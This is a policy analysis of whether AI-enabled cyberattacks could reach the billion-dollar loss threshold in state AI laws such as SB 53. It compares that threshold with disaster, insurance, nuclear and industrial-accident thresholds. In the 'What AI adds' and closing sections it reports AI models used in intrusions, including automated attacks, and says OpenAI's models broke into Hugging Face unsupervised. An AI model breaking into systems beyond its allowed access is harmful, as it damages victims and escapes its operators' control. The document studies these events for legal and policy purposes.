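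## Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks would exceed a billion dollars

Few physical attacks have destroyed a billion dollars of property, but by the usual estimates several cyberattacks have cost more than that. Much of the cost was lost business, which may not count toward the thresholds in the state AI laws.

The table lists five large attacks and one accident, the CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. Most of the estimates appear in Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026), a study of 24 costly cyber events since 1998. The Bybit figure is from Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an article for the think tank CSIS, and James Pearson of Reuters reported the figure for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). Amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

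| Event | What happened | Estimated loss | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive software spread to at least 65 countries | $10 billion | The White House |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransomware copied itself from computer to computer | $4 billion | Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware stopped a company that processes American medical claims | Up to $1.6 billion at first, later about $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth, the company's owner |
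| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | A faulty update crashed computers (accident) | $1.7 billion or $5.4 billion | Cyence; Parametrix, a rival firm |
| Bybit, 2025 | North Korean hackers robbed a cryptocurrency exchange | $1.5 billion | Value of the stolen currency |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Hackers stopped car factories for about five weeks | £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion) | The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre |

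The table has no attack from 2026. Reports of that year's AI-related intrusions, discussed below, give no loss near a billion dollars.

Johansmeyer's two costliest entries are the email worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), at about $73 billion each in 2025 dollars. Both figures are based on estimates by the consultancy mi2g. Critics accused mi2g of spreading fear, and it gave no method for its estimates.

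### How much of the loss is property

Ransoms are usually a small part of the cost of a cyberattack. Surnow reports that Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021, the casino company Caesars $15 million in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges $19 million in 2026. It would take 53 ransoms as large as the law firm's to exceed a billion dollars.

Lost business can cost far more. JLR's British factories typically build around 1,000 cars a day, according to *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025). The hackers stopped production without damaging any cars. The Cyber Monitoring Centre attributed the "vast majority" of the $2.55 billion loss to missing output at JLR and its suppliers. Other losses would reach a billion dollars only if they made up 39 percent of the total, which is hard to reconcile with "vast majority". JLR's accounts for the quarter to September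 2025 show about £196 million of exceptional costs from the attack.

The Change Healthcare attack is a closer case. UnitedHealth attributed roughly $2.2 billion of the 2024 cost to its direct response, which included restoring systems, and the remaining $0.9 billion to lost business. The ransom payment was about $22 million, less than 1 percent of the total. If a court counted the whole response as property loss, the loss would be more than twice the billion-dollar threshold, but it would probably fall short if the court counted only the ransom and the destroyed data.

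The total for the theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax falls even more when only property damage counts. Surnow lists $221.5 million of short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million of legal settlements, and at least $1 billion of security improvements that a court ordered. These add up to about $1.8 billion or more, but settlements and new security systems are not damage to property in the ordinary sense, so at most $221.5 million remains.

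NotPetya probably caused more than a billion dollars of property damage, because it erased the contents of so many computers. The drug company Merck, one of its victims, reported about $260 million of lost sales in 2017 and $285 million of other costs, mainly for repairs and disrupted manufacturing. If other victims' losses divided in the same way, about $5 billion of the $10 billion total was something other than lost sales, and only a fifth of that would need to be property damage to reach a billion.

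The simplest case is Bybit. Hackers stole $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency, so the entire loss is a loss of property.

| Event | Clearest property loss | Property loss alone above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Erased computers and data | Probably |
| WannaCry | Locked or lost data | Unclear |
| Change Healthcare | Ransom and damaged systems | Only if most response costs count |
| CrowdStrike outage | Very little, since the computers worked again after a fix | No |
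| Bybit | Stolen cryptocurrency | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Damaged computer systems | Probably not |

### Why estimates of one event differ several-fold

Victims and the specialists they hire know the most about an attack's cost, but they have little reason to share that information. Leiserson (2025) adds in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* that companies that do report costs differ on which ones to attribute to the attack. A single company can also give different totals for different purposes. Merck's 2017 accounts show about $545 million of lost sales and other costs after some insurance payments, but the company later sought $1.4 billion from its insurers.

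Insurance claims are more consistent, because an insurer checks them before it pays. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on 69,683 cyber claims, of which 38,181 have recorded losses. But claims show only what insurers covered, so an analyst has to guess the insured share to estimate the total loss.

That guess could explain most of the disagreement over the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose insurers paid $500 million, within the range of most industry estimates. If insurance covered 10 percent of the damage, the total was $5 billion, close to Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion. If it covered 29 percent, the total was $1.7 billion, Cyence's best estimate. Johansmeyer prefers the lower figure because insured and total losses were not far apart in other recent events.

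Another common method is to count stolen records and multiply by a standard cost. In 2023 hackers used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from many organisations. Two sources applied a cost of $165 per record and arrived at totals between $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer asked several insurers, who put the insured loss at about $700 million and agreed that the total was below $1 billion. The per-record method also gives an implausibly high loss of $198 million for one victim, the insurer Wilton Re, which is nearly 80 percent of its life and health premiums for a year. A court could find that the attack exceeded a billion-dollar threshold or fell just short of it, depending on which method it used.

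The estimates for NotPetya vary even more, from $3 billion to $57 billion. Both figures come from one study by researchers at RAND, and Johansmeyer rejects them as outliers in favour of the White House's estimate of $10 billion. Six of the largest victims disclosed losses totalling about $2.3 billion, so a state could probably have proved losses above a billion dollars without relying on a model.

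The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit, is trying to make such estimates comparable. Within 30 days of a serious incident, its technical committee rates the event from 1 to 5 according to its cost to the British economy and the number of people affected. The costs it counts include interrupted business at the victim and its suppliers, the emergency response, and the rebuilding of computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The attack on JLR was rated Category 3, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025).

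The Centre also has to decide what counts as one event. It treated the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as a single event and put the loss at £270 million to £440 million, but it left out an attack on Harrods around the same time. An American court applying the single-incident rule would face a similar decision. The decision would not matter in this case, because even the combined loss was below $600 million.

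The Centre's JLR estimate has a narrow range, £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, but other estimates measured different losses. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* cites analysts who put losses at about £50 million a week during the shutdown, or £250 million over five weeks. The Centre counted losses across the whole economy, including those of more than 5,000 affected organisations, and during the slow recovery after the factories reopened. JLR itself bore over half of the £1.9 billion, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

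The Centre's figures have two drawbacks for applying the AI laws. They cover only Britain, while SB 53 sets no geographical limit, and they include a great deal of lost output. A court would find the Centre's breakdown of costs more useful than its total.

Estimates for hypothetical attacks are even rougher. Fortune (2017) reported a scenario by Cyence and the insurance market Lloyd's in which a major attack on cloud computing would cost $53 billion on average and up to $121.4 billion. Lloyd's has also estimated that an attack that blacks out the northeastern United States would cost $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and that one on the global financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer gives these estimates little weight because there are so few real events to calibrate them against. But a developer assessing its model in advance has to use estimates like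 these, and even if the average for the cloud scenario were 50 times too high, the loss would still exceed a billion dollars.

Estimates of total cybercrime losses are of little help in judging how much damage a single attack could do. Cybersecurity Ventures (2026) repeats its projection of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), which scales up surveys of victims, finds direct losses of about $200 billion a year for individuals and another $200 billion for businesses, including their response costs. The projection also counts harms the surveys leave out, such as damaged reputations, but that is unlikely to explain a 26-fold gap. Even the $400 billion could consist entirely of small frauds, each causing far less than a billion dollars in losses.

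### The chance of a billion-dollar attack in a year

Cyber losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning most events are small but a few are large enough to dominate the total. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach in 2026 at $4.99 million, and NotPetya cost about 2,000 times that. SoBig and MyDoom together account for about 40 percent of the losses from Johansmeyer's 24 events. The average breach is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and it is better to count the large events directly.

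Johansmeyer's list has five attacks since 2009 that cost at least a billion dollars in 2025 money: WannaCry, NotPetya, MOVEit, Change Healthcare, and an attack on CDK, which sells software to car dealers. The list leaves out attacks on single victims and has no events from 2025. Adding Equifax, Bybit and JLR makes eight attacks in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or about 0.47 a year.

If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

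1 − e^(−0.47) = 0.38, or 38 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for a longer period and for property losses alone.

| Attacks counted | Number | Years | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of at least $1 billion, 1998–2025 | 24 | 28 | 0.86 | 58% |
| Total loss of at least $1 billion, 2009–2025 | 8 | 17 | 0.47 | 38% |
| Property loss probably above $1 billion, 2009–2025 | 2 | 17 | 0.12 | 11% |

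The property row contains only two cases, NotPetya and Bybit, so one more would change its estimate a lot. The chance is 38 percent or 11 percent depending on what counts as property, a larger difference than the choice between the two periods makes.

These numbers are rough. MOVEit and CDK are both at almost exactly a billion dollars, and without them the 38 percent falls to 30. Other attacks on single victims may be missing, and including them would raise the percentage. The attacks were also clustered, with all eight in just four of the 17 years: 2017 and the last three, 2023 to 2025.

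Johansmeyer sees a decline. In the study, 14 of the 24 events happened by 2004 and caused 82 percent of the losses, and no event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion. This is somewhat reassuring about enormous attacks, though it depends on the doubtful early estimates. It is less reassuring about a one-billion-dollar threshold, which attackers have passed in three consecutive years.

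The same eight attacks give a rough idea of how quickly attacks become rarer as losses grow. Only NotPetya cost more than $10 billion, so attacks above $1 billion were eight times as common as attacks above $10 billion. If cyber losses follow a power law like the one for terrorist attacks, the exponent is about −0.9 instead of −1.4, because 10 to the power 0.9 is about eight. This estimate depends on a single event, so it is useful mainly as an illustration.

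### What AI adds

The most capable hacking models of 2026 are in the class of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. According to Surnow, Anthropic reported that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown software flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 in the first month. This is strong evidence that AI speeds up an important step in an attack, although the figures come from the company that makes the model. But the companies using Mythos were looking for flaws in order to fix them, and most flaws never lead to an expensive attack.

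*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. On June 12 the American government also used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, another Anthropic model of the same class. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock notes that people disagree about how serious the flaw behind that decision was.

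Outsiders have had little chance to check what AI models can do in a cyberattack. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September the White House had given a handful of companies the outlines of its testing framework but had not published the details. More than two dozen advocates asked for their release. Even full test results would show only what a model can do to a target. Estimating losses also requires knowing how many people would attempt the attack and how well the victims would recover.

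In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

By October 2026 one person could do more than that group had done. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies during the couple of weeks that a researcher was watching. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reported that researchers estimated the campaign's cost at about $5,000, which is less than $50 per company.

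IBM found that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average. If each of 100 break-ins had cost that much, the total would have been $600 million, and the hacker would have needed 167 victims to exceed $1 billion. The real damage was probably much smaller, because a website break-in can be far less serious than the breaches IBM studies. Losses from many low-cost attacks could still add up, though the single-incident rule might prevent a court from combining them.

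In November, Google's threat researchers described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Russian-speaking hackers ran it with a system the researchers named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Such tools succeed without human help, but they trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. These traces should help defenders who are watching and may help investigators establish whether a person was directing the attack.

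Canada discovered a breach of its export-permit system on November 25. Deccan Chronicle's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026) called it an AI-enabled attack. The breach affected about 125,000 documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026) reported in early December that officials had found no other compromised data. The breach could do great harm to Canadian companies or national security without producing a large dollar figure, because copying a document leaves the original in place and few export permits have a market price.

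Surveys show that attackers commonly use AI, but estimates of how often vary. IBM, which sells security services, found AI in one in four malicious breaches, 56 percent more than a year earlier. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a much higher share for ransomware. The two figures may rest on different definitions of AI use, which could include both writing a convincing email with a chatbot and letting a model run the whole attack. Neither figure measures how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

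If AI doubled the number of cyberattacks of every size, the yearly chance of an attack with a total loss of at least a billion dollars would rise from 38 to 61 percent. Counting only property losses, the chance would rise from 11 to 21 percent.

If AI left the number of attacks unchanged but made each one 20 percent more expensive, attacks over a billion dollars would become about 18 percent more common under the power law above, because 1.2 to the power 0.9 is about 1.18. The yearly chance of such an attack, based on total losses, would rise from 38 to about 43 percent. The 20 percent figure is the gap between IBM's average cost for AI-enabled breaches and its average for all breaches. AI may not be the cause of that gap, since skilled attackers might both use more AI and choose richer victims.

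Doubling is an assumption, and AI may not affect large and small attacks equally. If it mainly helps beginners rob small businesses, the number of attacks could rise tenfold with hardly any more reaching a billion dollars. The attacks that did reach a billion each involved a flaw in software that thousands of organisations used, a company that a whole industry depended on, or a very large sum that thieves could move at once. AI that finds flaws in widely used software could make the first kind much easier.

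AI could also make such attacks harder if defenders find the flaws first. Anthropic at first let only about fifty organisations use Mythos, then about 200, most of them large multinationals. This protects the most widely used software but may not protect lesser-known companies like CDK, which few people outside the car trade had heard of before hackers shut it down. Defenders also have less time to respond. Surnow reports that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, though part of that fall must have happened before models could hack well.

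### Large enough, but usually outside the law

The loss data suggest that ordinary large attacks can cause a billion dollars in losses. Human hackers did so repeatedly before AI could do most of the work, so a model would not need superhuman skill to match what the NotPetya or Bybit attackers did. A developer whose model can run whole intrusions would therefore find it hard to argue that a billion-dollar attack is unforeseeable.

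SB 53 still might not cover many of the attacks that people make with AI, because its cyberattack pathway applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. People planned and directed all eight of the attacks counted above. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters", which may be enough oversight to keep an attack outside the definition.

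The same condition would probably exclude a new NotPetya that a frontier model wrote for a criminal. The software would spread without human guidance, but it would be an ordinary program, not an AI model.

The causation requirement probably excludes few additional attacks. It is hardest to meet when a model only advises experienced hackers, and those attacks usually would not count anyway because humans direct them.

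Both views are right about different attacks. The dollar threshold is low enough for ordinary attackers to reach, but the oversight condition excludes most of their attacks from the law. The law may cover more attacks as hackers supervise their AI less to save time. Google's automated case suggests that some have already stopped supervising, and no hacker was directing OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

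Suppose a developer expects its model, acting unsupervised, to carry out 5 percent of the attacks that cause more than a billion dollars of property loss. At the historical rate of 0.12 such attacks a year, the chance that its model causes one is about 0.6 percent a year. If AI doubles the rate, the chance is about 1.2 percent a year. The 5 percent is invented, and a developer would have to defend its own number. But chances of this size are not obviously negligible, and the statute does not settle whether they are "material".

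Under the same power law, halving the threshold to $500 million, the amount in SB 1047, would nearly double the number of attacks large enough to meet it, but would still leave out attacks that people direct. To cover those, a legislature would have to change the oversight condition. It could also count response costs as property loss, which could put an attack like the one on Change Healthcare above the billion-dollar threshold.

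## How numeric thresholds have worked in disaster, insurance and accident law

Laws on terrorism insurance, disaster aid, nuclear power and industrial accidents have used amounts of money and numbers of casualties as thresholds for decades. Most have more than one threshold, or count more kinds of harm than the AI laws do. Their record suggests that numeric thresholds can work well, except when a law relies on a single dollar amount that nobody updates.

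| Threshold | What crossing it does | Who decides | Adjusted for inflation? | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism insurance | Lets insurers claim federal money | Secretary of the Treasury | No | Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 |
| US disaster aid | Supports a state's request for federal money | The President, advised by FEMA | Yes, every year | Washington State windstorm, 2024 |
| US nuclear accidents | Removes some of the operator's legal defences | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
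| EU industrial accidents | Requires a report to the European Commission | National authorities | No | Buncefield fire, 2005 |
| Chinese work accidents | Sets who investigates and the range of fines | The government at the matching level | No | Beijing hospital fire, 2023 |
| Chinese cybersecurity incidents | Requires a report within hours | The network's operator, then regulators | No | In force only since November 2025 |
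| US billion-dollar disasters | Adds the event to a list | The list's compilers | The losses are, the billion is not | Older disasters that join the list late |

### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which has the government share large losses with insurers. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025) describes the act's two minimums. The Secretary of the Treasury can certify an attack as terrorism only if it causes more than $5 million of insurance losses. Even then, the government pays nothing until the year's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million, the program trigger. Once losses pass the trigger, each insurer bears a deductible of 20 percent of its premiums, and the government pays 80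 percent of the rest.

Congress has never changed the $5 million minimum, which would have been nearly $9 million in 2025 if it had kept pace with consumer prices. The original act had no program trigger. Congress set one at $50 million for 2006 and $100 million for 2007, and a 2015 law raised it by $20 million a year until it reached $200 million in 2020. These increases went well beyond inflation because they were part of a long effort to make insurers bear more of the risk.

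The Boston Marathon bombing killed three people and injured more than 260, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with terrorism, but Treasury never certified the attack under TRIA. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, puts insured losses on the relevant policies at only $2.1 million, below the certification minimum. TRIA covers commercial property and casualty insurance but not health or life insurance, so much of the harm to people did not count toward that minimum. An attack of this size would meet California's casualty threshold if at least 48 of the injured had serious injuries.

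Treasury reviewed the Boston bombing internally without telling the public. Insurers could not tell whether the attack had failed the $5 million test or the separate test of intent to coerce the public or the government. More than a year later, Treasury still had not announced a decision, and the statute set no deadline, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014).

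Losses from the Boston bombing were about 2 percent of the $100 million trigger then in force, too low for federal payments. Certification still mattered to businesses because many insurance policies define terrorism by reference to it. If Treasury had certified the bombing, businesses that had declined terrorism cover could have lost their claims. A lawyer quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* therefore called the lack of certification a win for policyholders, especially small businesses. But a business owner interviewed by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, had paid for terrorism cover, received nothing and cancelled it.

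TRIA expires at the end of 2027, and both chambers of Congress have voted to extend it to 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the certification minimum to $10 million for attacks from 2029 on, an increase roughly in line with inflation from 2002 to 2029.

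The Senate passed its own bill on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). As introduced, that bill extended the program without other changes (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026, *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*). At the end of September, the chambers still had to agree on a single text. Insurers wanted them to do so in 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*).

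The House bill would also require the Secretary to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review and to decide within 90 days of the notice. The Secretary could extend the review to a year after the damage. But these deadlines apply only once the Secretary starts a review, and the bill does not say when that must happen. GAO notes that in the United Kingdom, the Treasury has 21 days to decide once the company that runs the terrorism insurance program asks for a review. The British deadline is harder to avoid because someone outside the ministry can start it.

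### Disaster aid

When a governor asks for a disaster declaration, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) compares the estimated cost of public repairs and emergency work with a fixed sum per state resident. It then advises the President, who decides whether to declare a major disaster under the Stafford Act. A declaration can release federal money for repairs, including those to roads and public buildings.

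FEMA adjusts the per-resident sum for consumer prices every October. It was $1.63 from October 2021 (FEMA 2021) and $1.77 a year later, after prices had risen 8.3 percent (FEMA 2022). Since October 2026 it has been $2.01, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*. That is about $1.2 million for Wyoming and $79 million for California at their 2020 census populations.

A sum per resident partly accounts for a state's ability to cope, because a flood that costs $5 million burdens Wyoming more than California. The OECD's definition of an AI disaster also refers to a community's ability to cope. FEMA's method shows that a law can use a number to account for this ability, although population is only a rough guide to a state's resources.

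FEMA uses a separate threshold to judge a disaster's effect on a single county, which was $4.72 per resident from October 2024, according to its *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator* (2024). For very large disasters, FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets $189 per resident as the level for recommending a larger federal share of the costs. For California, that is about $7.5 billion. The federal share can then rise from 75 percent to as much as 90 percent, according to Govly's *FEMA Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator for Disaster Cost Share Recommendations* (2026).

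The per-resident figures are only a guide. The Stafford Act forbids the government to exclude an area from aid solely because of an arithmetic formula based on income or population. A state can also exceed the figure and get nothing. Washington State asked for help with about $34 million of damage from a November 2024 windstorm, more than twice the formula's figure of $14.6 million at the time. The federal government refused in April 2025, and Governor Bob Ferguson objected that the state had met the criteria. Because the President remains free to decide, the figures give states little of the certainty that numeric thresholds are supposed to provide.

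A threshold can also lose value before inflation adjustments begin, as FEMA's did. The agency adopted a figure of one dollar per resident in 1986 but did not start adjusting it until 1999. The later adjustments prevented further erosion but did not restore the value lost in those 13 years. GAO calculated in 2012 that if FEMA had adjusted the figure from the beginning, about a quarter of 508 disasters declared from 2004 to 2011 would not have met it.

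### Nuclear accidents

Under American nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an accident an *extraordinary nuclear occurrence* if the accident passes two tests. The plant's operator then loses several legal defences, so victims can win compensation without proving negligence.

The first test concerns radiation outside the plant. One way to meet it is a possible dose to someone's whole body of more than 20 rem, several times the 5 rem that American rules allow a nuclear worker in a year. The second test concerns harm outside the plant, and any one of these findings is enough:

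- five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the radioactive material;
- one person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together at least $5 million;
- at least 50 people suffer $5,000 of damage each, and the total is at least $1 million.

The last finding covers losses spread over many people. The regulation also defines damage to include the cost of restoring property, the loss of its use, and the cost of protective measures such as evacuation. SB 53 has no comparable rules on losses or time limits.

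The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was the main test of these criteria. About a year later, the Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Official studies put the highest likely dose to anyone outside the plant at less than 0.1 rem, a two-hundredth of the required level, so the accident did not meet the first criterion. It might well have met the second, because a 1981 settlement provided $20 million for the economic losses of nearby people and businesses.

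The worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power was not classed as extraordinary. The criteria for that category worked if they were meant to help people injured by radiation, since the measured doses were very low, but failed if they were meant to make compensation easier after any nuclear disaster. The classification did not depend on the dollar figures. SB 53's oversight condition could likewise exclude a cyberattack regardless of the dollar damage.

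The dollar figures date from the 1960s and are not adjusted for inflation. Five million dollars in 1968 would be more than $45 million today, so inflation alone has made the damage test much easier to meet.

### Industrial accidents in Europe

The Seveso III Directive of 2012 regulates sites in the European Union that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Its name comes from the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Annex VI lists the accidents that national authorities must report to the European Commission. Any one of these consequences is enough:

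- one death;
- six people injured on the site, or one person outside it, who stay in hospital for at least 24 hours;
- a home outside the site that is damaged and unusable;
- evacuation or confinement for more than two hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500;
- loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours, if the same calculation gives at least 1,000;
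- damage of at least two million euros on the site or 500,000 euros outside it;
- lasting damage to half a hectare of protected habitat, or specified amounts of other land and water;
- effects in another country.

A large enough release of a dangerous substance also qualifies, even if it harms nobody. Authorities are also meant to report near misses that other sites could learn from.

The fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 shows why several measures are useful. It was one of the most expensive industrial accidents in British history, but a rule that counted only deaths would not have covered it, because nobody died. The fire injured 43 people, most of them slightly, and about 2,000 people had to leave their homes. It happened under the previous directive, which had almost the same list. An evacuation of 2,000 people exceeds 500 person-hours after 15 minutes, so this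 one qualified once it had lasted more than two hours. The official investigation put the cost at close to one billion pounds, or well over $1.5 billion at the time.

A threshold in person-hours would also work for the two-day power failure that was hard to classify under the EU's AI Act. If 100,000 people lost electricity for 48 hours, the total would be 4.8 million person-hours, 4,800 times the Seveso minimum of 1,000. Nobody would have to decide whether the disruption was "irreversible". An AI law would need a much higher minimum, because a routine fault that cuts off 500 homes for an afternoon could exceed 1,000 person-hours.

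The minimums can be this low because they only trigger a report, which the authorities have up to a year to complete. The money amounts haven't changed since the 1996 directive, so inflation has lowered them considerably in real terms. This does little harm in a reporting rule, because it only means that the Commission is told about a few more accidents.

### China's tiers

China's 2007 regulation on work accidents sorts them into four tiers. An accident belongs to the highest tier it reaches on any one measure. A 2021 law sets the usual ranges of fines for a company responsible for the accident.

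| Tier | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) | Who investigates | Fine (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | National government | 10–20 million |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50–100 million | Province | 2–10 million |
| Larger | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10–50 million | City | 1–2 million |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million | County | 0.3–1 million |

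The top tier's threshold of 100 million yuan is about $14 million, a small fraction of the $1 billion in the AI laws. The tiers also give a death more weight than a serious injury. An accident reaches the top tier with 30 deaths or 100 serious injuries, while SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries equally.

Counting deaths and serious injuries separately also causes a problem. An accident with 29 deaths and 99 serious injuries stays in the second tier despite its 128 casualties, which would put it far above the threshold of 50 under California's method. A legislature could avoid both problems by adding deaths and serious injuries together with different weights, for example by counting three serious injuries as one death.

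A fire at a Beijing hospital in April 2023 killed 29 people, one short of the top tier. At that death toll, the investigation would normally fall to the city of Beijing, which has the rank of a province. But the regulation lets a higher level of government take over an investigation when it thinks this necessary, and the national government did so. This power softens the cliff effect, because one death more or less need not decide who investigates. A lower level of government, however, cannot take an investigation away from a higher one.

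The regulation also requires officials to update the count if another victim of a work accident dies within 30 days, or within seven days for road accidents and fires. The new count can move the accident up a tier.

Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, a cybersecurity incident falls into one of the top three tiers if it exposes the personal data of at least 100 million, 10 million or one million people, respectively, or causes direct losses of at least 100 million, 20 million or 5 million yuan. A long enough outage can also qualify. Operators of critical infrastructure must report such incidents within an hour. A theft like the one from Canada's export-permit system might still fall below these tiers, because the number of people affected is a poor measure of how sensitive a document is.

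### The list of billion-dollar disasters

The American list of billion-dollar weather disasters is the best-known use of the same dollar figure, though it has no legal effect. NOAA compiled it until 2025, when the research group Climate Central took it over. The list includes every disaster that cost at least $1 billion in today's dollars, so a storm in 1980 qualifies if it caused about $260 million of damage at the time.

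Adjusting past losses for inflation makes different years comparable, but the billion-dollar threshold still loses real value. A past disaster worth $980 million in today's dollars will pass a billion after about a year of 3 percent inflation, and the compilers will add it to the list. To keep the threshold's real value constant, they would have to raise it with inflation too.

Even fully adjusting a dollar threshold for inflation would not account for growth. If a town doubles in size, the same storm destroys about twice as much property. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem because businesses store more of their value in computers every year. An attack could cause more than a billion dollars in losses because there is more to damage, even if attackers have become no more skilful. Whether a law should correct for this growth depends on whether the threshold is meant to measure the harm to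 society or the danger of the tool.

### What an AI law could borrow

Tiers would help most with the dispute over whether 50 casualties is too few or too many. A statute could define three levels, say more than 5, 50 and 5,000 casualties, and have developers state which level each risk could reach. The public could then tell the risk of a chemical attack on a building from that of a pandemic, though SB 53 puts both in the same category. Developers would have more to estimate, and for a virus that spreads by itself the estimate might be little better than a guess. But they already have to consider how large a disaster could be to judge whether it would exceed 50 casualties.

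Additional measures would cover harms that casualty and property damage counts miss, such as long power cuts. But each measure also creates another point for lawyers to dispute, so a legislature should probably add only those that are easy to count, such as person-hours without electricity, and leave out harms like damage to public knowledge.

Automatic adjustment is easy if it starts at once, but FEMA started late and missed 13 years of adjustments. Since 2020, TRIA has tied one of its dollar amounts to the insurance industry's premiums rather than to consumer prices. That amount affects how much money Treasury must recover from insurers after an attack. An AI law could similarly tie a dollar figure to the size of the economy, though casualty figures need no adjustment of this kind.

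None of the three state laws names an official who declares that a catastrophe has occurred. If a developer and California's Attorney General disagreed about whether 49 or 51 people were seriously injured, a court would have to decide, perhaps years later. A named official could decide sooner, but the Boston case shows that the power to decide is not enough. The official also needs a deadline that someone else can trigger, and a duty to give reasons for deciding that no catastrophe has occurred.

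### Thresholds for events that have not happened

Most of these laws apply after an event. FEMA can inspect a broken bridge, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use radiation measurements from around Three Mile Island. SB 53 mainly concerns disasters that a developer thinks might happen, so there is usually no damage for an official to certify. Adjusting the threshold for inflation also matters less for a forecast. If an estimate of a future attack's cost could be wrong by a factor of ten, a 3 percent change in the threshold will rarely affect whether the estimate exceeds it.

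British safety regulation has a threshold designed for forecasts. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Health and Safety Executive, 2001) proposed that, at hazardous industrial sites, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of people and also concerns a single event, but it does not state a probability.

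If a developer estimated a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 60 people at a railway station, that would be 50 times the British limit. The limit is the same for 60 deaths as for 10 million, but some safety standards lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Scaled this way, the British limit for a pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a yearly chance of 1 in a billion. A chance of 1 in 100,000, which a court might dismiss as immaterial under SB 53, would be 10,000 times that limit.

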